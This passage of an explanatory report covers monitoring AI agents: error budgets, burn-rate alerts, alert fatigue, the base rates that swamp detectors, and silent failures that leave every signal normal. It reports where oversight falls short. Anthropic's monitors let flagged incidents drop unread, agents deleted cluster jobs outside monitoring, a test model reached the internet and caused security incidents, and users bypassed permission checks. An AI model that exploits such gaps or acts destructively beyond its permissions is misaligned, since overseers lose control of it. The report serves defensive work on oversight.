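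The point about honesty is stronger, because the check that blocks refunds above $500 could have a bug. "None" in the table is therefore the number of violations the company will tolerate, not a prediction. Even if a million independent runs contain no violation, the company can only be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in a million. It should publish that estimate, but it can still stop the agent after a single violation. An error budget is unsuitable for the worst events because it would also permit the agent to keep running after one.

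Writing a prohibition as a 100% SLO also leaves an error budget of zero, so calculating the burn rate means dividing by zero. Microsoft's specification treats a zero budget as exhausted even before the agent has done anything, and its default target for policy compliance is 100%. It is simpler to enforce prohibitions through permissions and investigate every breach.

### Ten runs a day

Suppose another agent approves large payments to suppliers and runs ten times a day. One failure makes that day's failure rate 10%, which is a burn rate of 100 for a 99.9% SLO. Over 30 days, the error budget is 0.1% of 300 runs, or 0.3 failures, so a single failure uses more than three months' budget.

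This is weak evidence of whether the agent has become worse. An agent that fails on 0.1% of runs has a 26% chance of at least one failure in a month, while one that fails three times as often has a 41% chance of completing the month without one. To show with 95% confidence that the agent meets 99.9%, the company would need 2,995 runs in a row without a failure. That would take about ten months, and the agent's model or prompt would probably change before then.

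Google discusses a service with ten requests an hour, where one failure uses 13.9% of the month's budget. (Google puts the burn rate at 1,000, but its own definition gives 100.) It suggests several remedies, each with drawbacks for an agent:

- *Add artificial traffic.* Test payments can reveal faults before a real one fails. But if the company counts them in the SLI, 990 successful tests would reduce one real failure in ten to a failure rate of 0.1%.
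- *Combine several small services.* If the payment agent shares an SLO with the refund agent, it could fail on every run without anyone noticing.
- *Lower the target or lengthen the period.* This produces fewer alerts, but a 99% SLO for supplier payments would allow three wrong payments a month.
- *Make each failure less harmful.* The company could hold payments for a day so that staff can cancel them, which would help at any volume.

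Google also notes that when each request is valuable and nobody can retry it, a business may want to investigate every failure, although an alert comes too late to prevent the failure that triggered it. At ten runs a day, staff can go further and check every payment before it goes out. An SLO becomes useful when it allows enough failures for a change in their number to be meaningful. With 10,000 runs a month, a 99.9% SLO allows ten failures a month.

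### When every run changes at once

High volume doesn't make runs independent. Suppose a new prompt leads the million-run agent to refund the customer's most recent order, regardless of which order the complaint names, and this is wrong in 3% of runs. At the resulting burn rate of 30, the agent uses its whole monthly error budget in a day. A year of good results under the old prompt would not have predicted this.

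The usual protection is to release the change to a few users first. Google gives the example of a service with a 99.999% target, where a total failure would use up the error budget in 26 seconds. If the faulty change reaches only 1% of users, engineers have 43 minutes before the budget runs out.

The package page for Microsoft's *Agent SRE* includes a sample release plan. The new version first runs in preview mode for an hour, then handles 5% of real traffic for two hours and 25% for four hours before taking over completely. The software returns to the old version if the burn rate exceeds 5, costs look abnormal or any policy violation occurs.

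For the million-run agent, the 5% stage covers about 139 runs. One failure among them gives a burn rate of about 7, which is enough to cancel the release. A version that fails 1% of the time, ten times the allowed rate, has a 25% chance of passing this stage. A version that exactly meets the 99.9% target has a 13% chance of failing at least once and being withdrawn. The 25% stage covers about 1,389 runs and would almost certainly expose the bad version, so operators shouldn't shorten it just because the first stage went well. An agent with ten runs a day would probably handle no runs in either stage.

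Staged releases protect only against changes that the company makes. Microsoft's tutorial lists model updates that silently change an agent's decisions as a failure specific to agents. If the model's provider makes the update, it can reach every run at once, and a rule that stops releases when the budget runs out won't reverse it. The rule could also delay a corrected prompt, so it needs an exception for fixes.

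Several agents can also fail together if they use the same model. *The CASE Framework* recommends using different models for critical work so that one fault is less likely to affect all of them. It also suggests measuring how many further failures each failure causes on average, and keeping that number below 1. At 0.5, each original failure leads to about two failures in total, and at 0.9, to about ten. If each agent has its own error budget, those ten failures may be spread across so many agents that none exceeds its budget, so the company should also count failures across all agents that share a model or memory.

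## How many alerts can people handle, and what makes one worth sending?

A service level objective protects customers only if someone finds out in time that the agent is missing it. Engineers use the word "page" for an alert that interrupts someone immediately. A company has to choose carefully which events justify a page, because people who get too many stop responding properly.

### When to page someone

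Before Google's engineers add a rule that pages someone, they ask whether the problem is urgent, whether the person can do anything about it, and whether it is harming users or about to. They also want every page to concern a new problem that needs human judgement, since a program can handle any problem that has a fixed response. They are this strict because a person can react with urgency only a few times a day. When pages arrive more often, engineers skim or ignore them, and sometimes miss a real one.

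If the refund agent starts refunding the wrong order for dozens of customers an hour, someone should get a page. If it attempts a $600 refund without approval and the payment system refuses, a ticket is enough, because the control worked and the investigation can wait until morning.

A company should page someone for serious harm whether or not the victim can see it. Google looks for harm that users can see, which is too narrow for agents because a customer may never find out that an agent sent their address to a stranger.

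Google also advises against alerts that fire because "something seems a bit weird", except in security audits of very narrow components. But odd behaviour may be the first sign that an agent is doing harm nobody has written a rule against. For example, the refund agent might begin reading the order histories of customers who haven't complained. The company can queue such runs for reviewers to read during working hours, and page someone only for clear failures.

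### Alerts based on burn rate

The simplest rule for a 99.9% SLO sends an alert whenever more than 0.1% of requests fail over ten minutes. Google calculates that this rule could send 144 alerts a day while the service still met its SLO.

Google instead recommends alerts based on the burn rate, which is how fast failures are using up the error budget. A team decides how much of the budget can go before someone should know, and converts that share into a threshold:

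threshold = share of budget spent × length of SLO period ÷ length of window

A 30-day period has 720 hours, so using 2% of the error budget in one hour means a burn rate of 0.02 × 720, or 14.4. The alert fires only if the burn rate exceeds 14.4 over both the past hour and the past five minutes. Checking the past hour filters out problems too small to matter. The five-minute check confirms that the problem is still happening, so the alert stops about five minutes after the failures end instead of an hour later.

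| Long window | Short window | Burn rate threshold | Budget spent | Notification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5 minutes | 14.4 | 2% | Page |
| 6 hours | 30 minutes | 6 | 5% | Page |
| 24 hours | 2 hours | 3 | 10% | Ticket |
| 3 days | 6 hours | 1 | 10% | Ticket |

Commercial monitoring products have adopted these numbers, including the one documented in Splunk's *Burn rate alerts*.

In the earlier example, an agent handles a million runs a month, and a faulty prompt makes it refund the wrong order in 3% of runs. If nothing else is failing, the first alert in the table fires after about 29 minutes, when 20 customers have had the wrong refund. It can fire only if a program is comparing the order numbers in the action record.

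These thresholds don't work for agents with low targets. Google points out that under a 90% SLO, a total outage uses only 1.4% of the monthly error budget in an hour, so an alert that fires when 2% is used in an hour can never fire. The same is true of any SLO below about 93%. An agent that does difficult tasks may well have an SLO that low, and its operators would need a lower alert threshold.

Microsoft's draft specification for agents uses a single 24-hour window for both of its default alerts. If an operator calculates the burn rate in the usual way, the critical alert, set at a burn rate of 10, doesn't fire until a third of the month's budget is gone. The agent's status can then stay critical for up to a day after the problem ends.

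### What fatigue does to attention

Alert fatigue is when people pay less attention to alerts because they receive too many, most of which need no action. At Google, the team that ran the Bigtable storage system received emails and pages constantly because its SLO measured average speed, which the slowest 5% of requests dragged down. Engineers spent so long sorting through the alerts that they often missed the few problems that affected users. The team turned off the email alerts and temporarily loosened the SLO so that it had time to fix the causes. Google doesn't say how many alerts the team received. A company could easily repeat the mistake with agents by setting a target for something that doesn't matter much to customers.

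Hospitals use the same term for staff who stop reacting to bedside alarms. But a nurse can often check on a patient in seconds, while a reviewer may need several minutes to read an agent's run.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of how well people supervise an agent that repeatedly asks for permission. In the study, 1,053 paid testers used the coding agent and approved or refused its commands. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one approval prompt with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

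Fatigue explains only part of this result, since the testers missed more than four in five dangerous commands even when they were fresh. They were in a test environment, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own code. Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose the timing of the swap at random. If it didn't, the testers who had clicked through 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start.

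Anthropic used the study to justify replacing most prompts with an automated classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. An earlier version missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped in a university test with ambiguous tasks, according to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

In ordinary use, people approved 97% of Claude Code's prompts. Most of the commands they approved were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But in its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged its employees' review of commands to be weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant. It suggested that employees had become less cautious because they almost never found anything malicious.

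These findings probably apply best to people who approve an agent's actions all day, such as staff who sign off on refunds. People who review alerts afterwards have more time, and finding problems is their job rather than an interruption to it. Their attention may still fade if nearly every alert is false, but a company can't use the 5% figure to estimate by how much.

### Ten harmful runs in 100,000

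Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 runs a day, of which ten are harmful. A detector catches 95% of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

- True alerts: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- False alerts: 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000
- Share of alerts that are real: 9.5 ÷ 1,009.4 ≈ 0.9%

A reviewer would open more than 100 alerts for each harmful run. At five minutes per alert, reading one day's alerts would take 84 hours, a full day's work for more than ten people.

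Alerts on agent runs have a base-rate problem. Harmless runs outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to 1, so even a small error rate on the harmless runs produces far more false alerts than true ones.

| False positive rate | False alerts per day | True alerts per day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 9.5 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9.5 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 9.5 | 48.7% |
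| 0.001% | 1 | 9.5 | 90.5% |

Catching more of the harmful runs would barely change these shares. If the detector caught all ten but still wrongly flagged 1% of harmless runs, the share of real alerts would rise from 0.94% to 0.99%. For half the alerts to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. Even with no false alarms, the company would need to test the detector on about 30,000 harmless runs to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.01%.

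Buyers of a detector should also ask whether its false positive rate is per step or per run. A detector that checks every step of a 50-step run and wrongly flags 0.1% of steps will flag about 5% of harmless runs, assuming the errors are independent. For this company, that means about 5,000 false alerts a day.

Anthropic faced a larger version of the problem in 2026, when it searched its records for tests in which a model had gained access to the internet and caused a security incident. It scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs such as public web addresses and flagged 9.2 million. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts and picked out the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about. A person spending one minute on each flagged transcript would have needed about 77 years of full-time work.

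### How much one AI company reviews

Anthropic also publishes figures on how it monitors its employees' use of agents. In February, a supervising model was checking at least 10% of code edits and commands for more than 90% of employees, and produced about 10,000 flags a week. A second model removed common kinds of false alarm. A researcher then read summaries of the remaining flags and about 20 full transcripts a week, or about one for every 500 original flags.

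By April, Anthropic had monitors that flagged about 1% of the traffic they covered. If almost all of those flags were false, the false positive rate was close to the one in the example above. A second stage discarded 95% of one monitor's flags. In both April and August, researchers reviewed about 50 runs a week by hand, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on a security blog.

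Because the queue has so few places, a detector can flag a real incident that never reaches a researcher. In two incidents before the April report, a model accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. The first stage flagged both, but the second stage didn't pass either to a researcher. Anthropic thinks this was probably because the second stage prioritized the more catastrophic risks it was looking for.

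Other incidents may never reach the first stage. The August report, as summarized on rud.is, describes another agent that deleted many jobs while running outside the monitoring, and staff learned of it only from the deletion. According to the same summary, all the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating occurred in a type of traffic that the monitors sampled at 0.2%.

### Shortening the queue

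The easiest alerts to remove are those with a shared cause. If a faulty prompt leads to 3,000 wrong refunds in a day, reviewers need one alert with a count of 3,000. Burn-rate alerts need grouping too, since a sudden outage can trigger several of the alerts in Google's table at once. Microsoft's specification suppresses repeats of an alert for only five minutes, so a constant fault could still trigger 288 messages a day.

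Grouping can hide a different problem that looks similar. One of the 3,000 wrong refunds might have gone to a customer who tricked the agent, and the count wouldn't show that. Reviewers can reduce this risk by opening the largest refunds in each group and a few others at random.

A company can also fix the number of runs people read, say 50 a day, and rank the flagged runs by how likely and how serious the harm is. This keeps the workload predictable and gives reviewers time to read each run properly. But runs below the cut-off go unread, and a large incident can push unrelated harm below it. Reserving some places for each kind of harm would have given Anthropic a better chance of seeing the deleted jobs.

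Adding a second check greatly shortens the queue but loses some harmful runs. To test its second stage, Anthropic added five transcripts to a day's traffic. They came from an internal exercise in which people had created examples of attacks, and the second stage surfaced four of them. Suppose the company with 100,000 runs a day added a check that likewise discarded 95% of alerts and kept 80% of the harmful runs. Its queue would fall from 1,009 alerts to about 50, of which 7.6, or about 15%, would be real. The company would also miss roughly two more harmful runs a day.

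Five transcripts are too few to rely on, since the true share that the second stage keeps could be as low as 28%. Anthropic also changes its filters regularly without measuring how many harmful runs the new ones lose. Adding a second detector may remove fewer false alarms than expected, because the same unusual but harmless runs are likely to confuse both detectors. If their errors were independent, two detectors that each wrongly flag 1% of runs would both flag the same harmless run only 0.01% of the time.

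A fixed rule avoids most of the base-rate problem for actions that the company has forbidden outright. "No refund above $500 without approval" produces a false alert only if the records are wrong. Such rules can't catch harm that nobody foresaw, and they need maintenance. Google suggests considering whether to remove alert settings that are used less than once a quarter. That makes sense for a rule about slow pages, but a rule against a forbidden action may be valuable even if it has never fired, so operators should test it regularly instead of deleting it.

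All these remedies leave runs unread, so the company should also check some that its detector didn't flag. In the example, the detector leaves about 99,000 runs a day unflagged and misses one harmful run every two days. If reviewers read 100 unflagged runs at random each day, they would take more than five years on average to find a harmful one. After a month without finding any, the company could be 95% confident only that the detector was missing fewer than about 100 harmful runs a day. Random audits can therefore reveal that a detector is missing many harmful runs, but they can't confirm that it is missing very few.

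Reviewers will find more missed harm if they focus on unflagged runs with large refunds or unusual tools. They can also plant known harmful runs to measure how many the detector catches, although this tests only for harm that someone thought to plant. Anthropic's researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from training and evaluations to check the models that scored them. They chose a substantial minority of the transcripts at random, by text search or by other methods that didn't depend on those models' scores, and found few important misses.

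### Asking first or alerting afterwards

An approval prompt can stop a wrong refund before the money moves, whereas most alerts arrive too late. But the agent has to wait for an answer, so the company can't queue prompts, rank them and ignore the lowest. If staff have to approve every action, they also have to review all the harmless ones. With ten harmful runs in 100,000 and one refund per run, they would approve about 10,000 refunds for each one they should refuse.

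People who tire of prompts often turn them off. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had bypassed permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed.

People seem to pay more attention when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the gap doesn't measure how well they spot danger. Still, a company could ask staff to approve only refunds above $100, and show them the order number from the complaint next to the one in the agent's refund request. A reviewer could then see that 1042 and 1067 don't match without reading the whole conversation.

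Restricting what the agent can do removes the need for many prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes running tools in a sandbox, an isolated environment that prevents dangerous actions. The drawback is that someone has to configure the sandbox for every new capability.

A system can block an action automatically and also alert a person. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, built for the company's internal tests, that looks for attempts to escape the test environment. It blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This suits tests because ending a harmless one by mistake does little harm. If the company in the example did the same with a 1% false positive rate, it would wrongly cut off 1,000 customers a day. Claude Code's auto mode blocks the action but lets the agent look for another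 way to do the task. It goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

Having people check everything the classifier allows would add little protection. In Anthropic's study, the testers stopped six of the 116 dangerous commands the classifier missed. Companies should save human approval for a short list of actions that are serious and hard to undo. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

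## Which failures leave every signal looking normal?

Some failures never trigger an alert, so sorting alerts well doesn't help with them. In a silent failure, every automated signal looks normal while something is going wrong, as with the refund on order 1067. Lost or altered telemetry can hide a failure, but many failures stay silent even when the record is complete and accurate.

### Gray failure in cloud services

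Cloud services handle broken hardware by detecting it and switching to a spare, which works well when a part stops completely. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) reports that, in their experience at Microsoft, most cloud incidents involved parts that kept running but ran badly, such as a network switch that dropped some of its traffic at random. The paper defines a gray failure as one where at least one application that uses a system detects a problem with it, while the system's own failure detector reports that the system is healthy.

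In one kind of incident, virtual machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud lost their network connection, for example because of a faulty driver. The failure detector ran on another computer and relied on a heartbeat from each virtual machine. But a program on the host machine collected the heartbeats locally and forwarded them, so they never crossed the connection that had failed. The detector still received them and classified the machines as healthy, so the failure went unnoticed until a customer complained.

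Redundant parts can make gray failures worse. If a request fans out to *m* servers, each reached through one of *n* switches chosen at random, the chance that it passes through a particular faulty switch is 1 − ((*n* − 1)/*n*)^*m*, or 96% with 32 switches and 100 servers. One faulty switch therefore delays nearly every request, and each added switch is another that could become faulty.

Huang and colleagues recommend that detectors measure something closer to what applications experience. A cloud service could read the network counters inside each virtual machine, or send test traffic between servers to measure the delays that applications would face. They expect some mismatch to remain, since a cloud service can't track how every customer uses it.

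With the refund agent, the customer corresponds to the application and the monitoring system to the detector. The customer may take much longer to notice a problem than an application would, because the agent has told them their money is on its way.

### Twenty-two silent failures in one agent system

In *When Errors Become Narratives*, independent researcher Wei Wu studied a personal assistant that had been in continuous use since March 2026. It runs on one Mac, uses models from eight providers, and has about 40 scheduled jobs that collect material, summarise it and send the results to the user's messaging apps. By June it had 4,286 unit tests, which check pieces of code separately, and 827 governance checks, which compare the system with written rules.

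Between April 9 and June 2, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something failed in live use while every automated indicator stayed green. The silence lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. Wu sorted the incidents by how the error escaped notice:

| What hid the error | Incidents | Example of the type |
|---|---|---|
| The live computer behaved differently from the test computer | 1 | A badly encoded character stopped a monitoring script for seven days |
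| The code relied on a false assumption | 4 | A program looked for a file in three wrong places and ran without it for five days |
| Software discarded the error or its cause | 5 | An exhausted quota reached the operator only as "502: Bad Gateway" |
| The system turned an error or unlabelled material into believable false output | 4 | A digest announced a software release that had never happened |
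| Someone missed an operational step, or a diagnostic tool failed | 8 | A finished daily job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

The long silent failures came from untested connections between components rather than from complicated code. In a 13-hour incident, the agent saved notes in a file called HEARTBEAT.md, a name that the surrounding software reserved for its own use. Any text in that file triggered an instruction for the model to reply with a short code if nothing needed attention. The gateway removed the code from outgoing messages, so the user received no replies, although every component worked as its programmers intended.

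The 60-day incident was a failing backup to an external drive. The Mac's security settings denied scheduled programs access to the drive and also blocked the tools Wu used to investigate. Those tools returned nothing, which the system recorded as a normal result. Wu ruled out six other explanations before finding the denials in the operating system's log.

### How an error page became an industry report

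One of the fabrications began with a single malformed character. A nightly job used a model to pick out themes from about 290 notes, and then used a model again to combine those themes into a report. *When Errors Become Narratives* traces the failure through five steps:

1. The malformed character cut short a request to the first model, and the server replied with an error, "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
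2. A logging function printed the error to the program's ordinary output.
3. The next program read that output as the model's answer and stored it with the other themes.
4. The second model, asked to find what the themes had in common, wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". Hugging Face is a website that hosts AI models, and there was no crisis.
5. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

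Wu calls this "fail-plausible" because the system converts an internal error into fluent, false output. The most important fix was to send log messages to the separate error channel. An alert on failed model calls would probably have caught this incident at the first step. By the fourth step, the second model was working normally, and its span would have looked like any other.

About 70% of the silent failures were discovered by a person reading the output as a user would, who noticed, for instance, that a digest looked shallow or hadn't arrived. The tests caught almost none, but that follows from how Wu chose the incidents, since a failure caught by a test never became silent.

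Wu also reviewed 15 of the incidents to judge what the governance checks could have done. The checks that existed beforehand would have fully prevented none and given a partial warning of two. Twelve of the incidents involved something that none of those checks covered. The checks added afterwards would at least partly block 13 of the 15 (87%) if they happened again. The 87% is a judgement about repeats of known failures, so an operator shouldn't expect the same protection against new ones.

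The study covers one system with an unusually attentive user, so its percentages may not hold elsewhere. Wu and Claude, which helped to build the system and draft the paper, classified the incidents without independent annotators. The study also includes only failures that someone eventually found, so the true maximum could be far longer than 60 days. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in the services that run language models, warns that incident records generally have the same bias because they rarely include failures that return a success code.

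*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) then describes an attempt to automate the reading of an assistant's daily output, using a program that applies fixed rules and has a model review any output that triggers one. In a small test, the rules caught all six known examples of false output and wrongly flagged none of four sound ones, but missed all four examples of new kinds of false output. More importantly, 16 of 24 past incidents had produced no text for the user, so no program that reads output could have found them. The program also had ten silent failures of its own. In one, it reported that a document had been cut off when the program had read only the first 2,000 characters.

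### Code that passes its tests

Many of Wu's incidents began in the software around the models, but agents also make silent mistakes in the work itself. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) looked for such mistakes in code that agents had written or repaired. They gave 150 Python tasks to seven agent frameworks, four of which divide the work among several agents. All seven used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. After discarding 20 runs without valid output, they had 1,030 traces.

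Each piece of code went through four checks. The first two checked whether it was valid Python and whether it passed the available functional tests. The third was a security scanner, and the fourth was a program that scored how easily an attacker could exploit the code. Code that passed the first two but failed either of the others became a candidate silent failure. Manual review confirmed 170 of the 252 candidates.

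| Type of failure | Cases | Share | What the agent did | Average exploitability score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 82 | 48.2% | Left out a protection that the task needed | 10.7 |
| Introduction | 52 | 30.6% | Added a weakness that wasn't there before | 8.0 |
| Inadequacy | 36 | 21.2% | Added a protection that an attacker could get around | 17.7 |

In one omission, an agent was asked to repair code that built a system command from a user's input, which lets an attacker insert their own commands. The agent limited the input's length and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call. The tests passed because they used only harmless input. Inadequate protections had the highest average score, and they may also mislead a reviewer who sees them and assumes they work.

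In the multi-agent frameworks, failures often spread from one agent to the next. In one task, the code had to open a file that a user had named, but the planning agent didn't specify that users must be kept inside a safe folder. The engineering agent followed the plan, and the reviewing agent approved the code after checking that it was complete. The three most common patterns of this kind account for 87 of the 115 multi-agent failures, and in all three a reviewing agent let the weakness through. But Bai and colleagues counted only weaknesses that reached the final code, so the figures don't show how many the reviewers caught.

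Different frameworks also made the same mistakes. On 26 tasks, at least three of the seven frameworks produced the same weakness, and these cases make up 107 of the 170. The shared model may explain this, but the shared tasks and prompts may too. Until someone repeats the experiment with several models, it is safer to assume that a second agent built on the same model will miss some of what the first one missed.

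About one run in six had a confirmed silent failure, but this isn't an estimate for agents in general. Bai and colleagues chose tasks partly to find more examples of patterns they had already seen, and they used GPT-4o-mini, which is far less capable than current models. A second author recoded 35 cases and agreed fairly well with the original coding, with a kappa of 0.71 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect).

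These failures passed the functional tests, but a scanner or a scoring program flagged every one. A company that ran both would have received those alerts, along with 82 false alarms. The study can't include weaknesses that passed all four checks.

### Queries that answer the wrong question

Suppose an analyst asks an agent to find the region that earned the most per active customer in the previous quarter, leaving out trial accounts. The agent writes a database query, runs it and names a region. But the query might have ranked regions by total revenue, included the trial accounts or used the calendar quarter instead of the company's financial quarter. In each case, the database would return a result without an error, and the analyst would have little reason to doubt it.

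An agent's query can run without an error and still return the wrong answer. In *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 questions from BIRD Mini-Dev, a public benchmark, using three ways of prompting the model. Depending on the prompt, 82 to 84 of the 100 queries ran without an error, but only 20 to 24 gave the reference answer. A monitoring system that only counted errors would therefore have recorded as successes about 60 queries per hundred whose answers differed from the reference. The test used a deliberately simple setup, and some questions allow more than one reasonable query, so a well-built agent should do much better.

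A wrong query can also return the right answer. For example, if a company has few trial accounts, a query that wrongly includes them may still return the right region until the number of trial accounts grows. Dutta and Moharir compared the tables, filters and calculations in each query with those in a reference query. Depending on the prompt, 45.8% to 59.1% of correct answers came from queries that failed this comparison. Each share is based on only 20 to 24 correct answers, so the lowest could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 67%. The comparison also rejected some valid queries written differently from the reference, so the true shares are probably lower.

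Dutta and Moharir propose that an agent write an "execution contract" before it runs a query, listing the tables, filters, grouping and measure it intends to use. A program can then check that the query matches the contract, and an analyst can read the contract without knowing the query language. This makes misunderstandings easier to see but doesn't prevent them. If the agent mistakenly writes "calendar quarter" in the contract and then uses the calendar quarter in the query, the two will still match. In the test, the agent that wrote contracts still got 76 of the 100 questions wrong.

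Agents sometimes replace an item they can't find with a similar one. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read 900 runs by three older models and found this failure in some of them. If order 1042 were missing from the list the refund agent received, the agent could refund order 1067 instead.

### Five gaps in the record

The failures in these studies have different technical causes, but most fall into one or more of five gaps between what telemetry records and what an overseer needs to know. The refund agent could fall into any of them:

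| Gap | Example | Would richer telemetry close it? |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome lies outside the trace | The payment system accepts a refund to a bank account that the customer has closed | No, someone has to check the bank's records |
| The trace records the act but not its purpose or authority | The agent uses a supervisor's permission a day after it expired | Yes for authority, only partly for purpose |
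| The failure is an omission | A complaint arrives and the agent never answers it | Only with a separate list of what should have happened |
| Cause and effect are far apart | The agent saves a wrong note about the refund policy and relies on it two weeks later | Mostly, but an earlier check of the note would be better |
| Harm appears only in aggregate | The agent refuses doubtful complaints from one region more often than from another | It can reveal the pattern, but not whether the refusals were wrong |

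### When the outcome lies outside the trace

*ExecWeave* (2026), a design for tracing agents, points out that a span may record what a program declared and not what it did to the computer. Spans alone therefore don't establish that the program did what it declared, even though a developer can put almost any fact in them.

Wu found a clear case in September. For about five months, two jobs had been saving notes with command options that the note-saving program didn't recognise. On 327 occasions, the program discarded the content, saved a note containing only the name of the first option, printed "recorded" and returned a success code. These notes went into the assistant's weekly reviews and nightly reports. Wu discovered the failure by chance, when a count that should have been positive came out as zero.

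More spans would only have added more success codes. Operators can catch such failures by checking what the action actually changed, preferably by a different route from the one the agent used. A program that opened each saved note and compared it with the original would have caught the first bad one. For refunds, the company can compare the refunds the agent reported with the bank's settlement records, which also show refunds that the payment system accepted but the bank later returned.

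Each such check lets the operator verify more of the outcome, but never all of it. The bank's records show that $89 reached the customer's account, but not whether the headphones were broken. An operator has to decide which record to treat as final, and name that record when reporting a success rate.

### When purpose and authority are missing

Suppose one supervisor lets the refund agent pay up to $500 for damaged goods, and another lets it pay up to $100 as a gesture of goodwill. The agent then refunds $300, which is allowed for damaged goods but not for goodwill. The span for the payment would look the same in either case. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) points out more generally that a span for a call to another system may not identify the human objective behind it, the authority the agent used or the reason for the call.

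*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) sets a test for closing this gap. An investigator should be able to find everything agents did under a given permission, including work they passed on to other agents, without guessing from the times of events. This requires every event to carry the ID of the permission behind it. The record of who authorised what must also be separate from the tree of spans, because one run may draw on several permissions and one permission may cover many runs.

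An ID isn't enough to show that the permission was valid. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) lists what a simple log of actions would need before an investigator could answer particular legal questions:

- Was the permission valid? The log needs its scope, when someone granted it, and whether anyone had revoked it by the moment of use.
- Could a person have intervened? The log needs to show who had the power to stop the agent and how long they had to do it.
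- Did protected data leave the company? The log needs labels for the type of data and for whether the channel led outside.

Richer telemetry can record permissions and data labels, since both are facts about the company's own systems. But the system that grants permissions should write the record, because an agent that misunderstands its authority would record it incorrectly.

The purpose of an action is harder to capture, because the agent's stated reason may not be what led to it. Comparing the action with the customer's request is more reliable.

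### When the failure is an omission

Software creates a span when a step begins, so a step that never begins leaves no span. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a test in which an airline agent had to change a customer's reservation. The agent looked up the customer and then transferred the conversation to a human without making the change. Neither call contains an error, and the transfer might have been right for a different request.

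Sometimes a whole process is missing. Wu found that a weekly check for software updates had been described in the system's documents for four months but never scheduled.

*GroundEval* (2026), a method for testing agents, includes a check for missing responses that operators could borrow. Someone defines a triggering event, the response that should follow and the time allowed. A program then scans the event log for triggers without a matching response. For the refund agent, the trigger would be a complaint, and the response would be a refund, a refusal or a transfer to staff within 24 hours.

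The list of complaints has to come from the company's inbox rather than the agent's traces. If a fault in the mail system stops a complaint from reaching the agent, there is no run and so no trace. The program also has to look everywhere the response could be, since a member of staff may have issued the refund by hand, and a single database may not show it.

These rules work only for steps that someone anticipated. A company can easily require an answer to every complaint, but it would struggle to list every protection that a piece of code might need. To find missing protections, it needs to test the finished work, such as by trying to break into the repaired program.

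### When cause and effect are far apart

Steinder and Franke give the example of an agent that reads an outdated record from its memory at step 3 and fails at step 18. An alert at step 18 would direct an engineer to the wrong step. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) reports that in 1,140 human-annotated failed runs, the decisive error came a median of 48 steps before the end, and in 28.4% of the runs more than 100 steps followed it.

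The cause can also lie in an earlier exchange. Wu's assistant once saved an automated alert in its chat history as an ordinary message. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied with made-up instructions for changing the computer's security settings. A trace of that reply alone would have shown the question and the answer but not the earlier alert.

The record often contains evidence of the failure, and people can find it by reading closely. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in each run and agreed well on which step it was (kappa of 0.73). Automated methods do much worse. On the runs in *LongRCA Bench*, the best of five existing methods picked the exact step 13.2% of the time, and a new one reached 24.1%.

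An operator can't count on the agent to notice and repair the original error either. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) tested agents that work across several desktop programs and keep only the last 20 steps in view. In 68.4% of the failures in its test set, the root cause was in a program that was no longer on the screen. When 25 steps separated the cause from its effect, none of the six agents in the comparison recovered without help.

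More detailed telemetry would help a lot here. Steinder and Franke note that OpenTelemetry's spans don't capture how fresh an agent's memory is. A company could record which stored notes the agent read, when each was written and which run wrote it. An engineer could then trace a bad refund to a wrong note written two weeks earlier and find every other run that had read it.

But this only makes the investigation faster. To prevent the bad refunds, the company would have to look outside the trace and compare the note with the actual refund policy when the agent saved it.

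### When harm appears only in aggregate

Each run can look acceptable even when the runs together cause harm, as with the customer who collected five refunds for one pair of headphones. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) argues that checking interactions one at a time can't reveal such harm.

Wu's assistant had a mild version of this problem. Its nightly report was meant to draw on the whole archive of notes, but almost all its citations came from a single month, because the software always sampled the same end of the archive. No single citation would have revealed the bias. The first repair passed 22 tests but moved the bias to the other end of the archive, and a person again noticed it. After a second repair, Wu added an alert for any report that cites fewer than three different months or takes more than 80% of its dates from one month.

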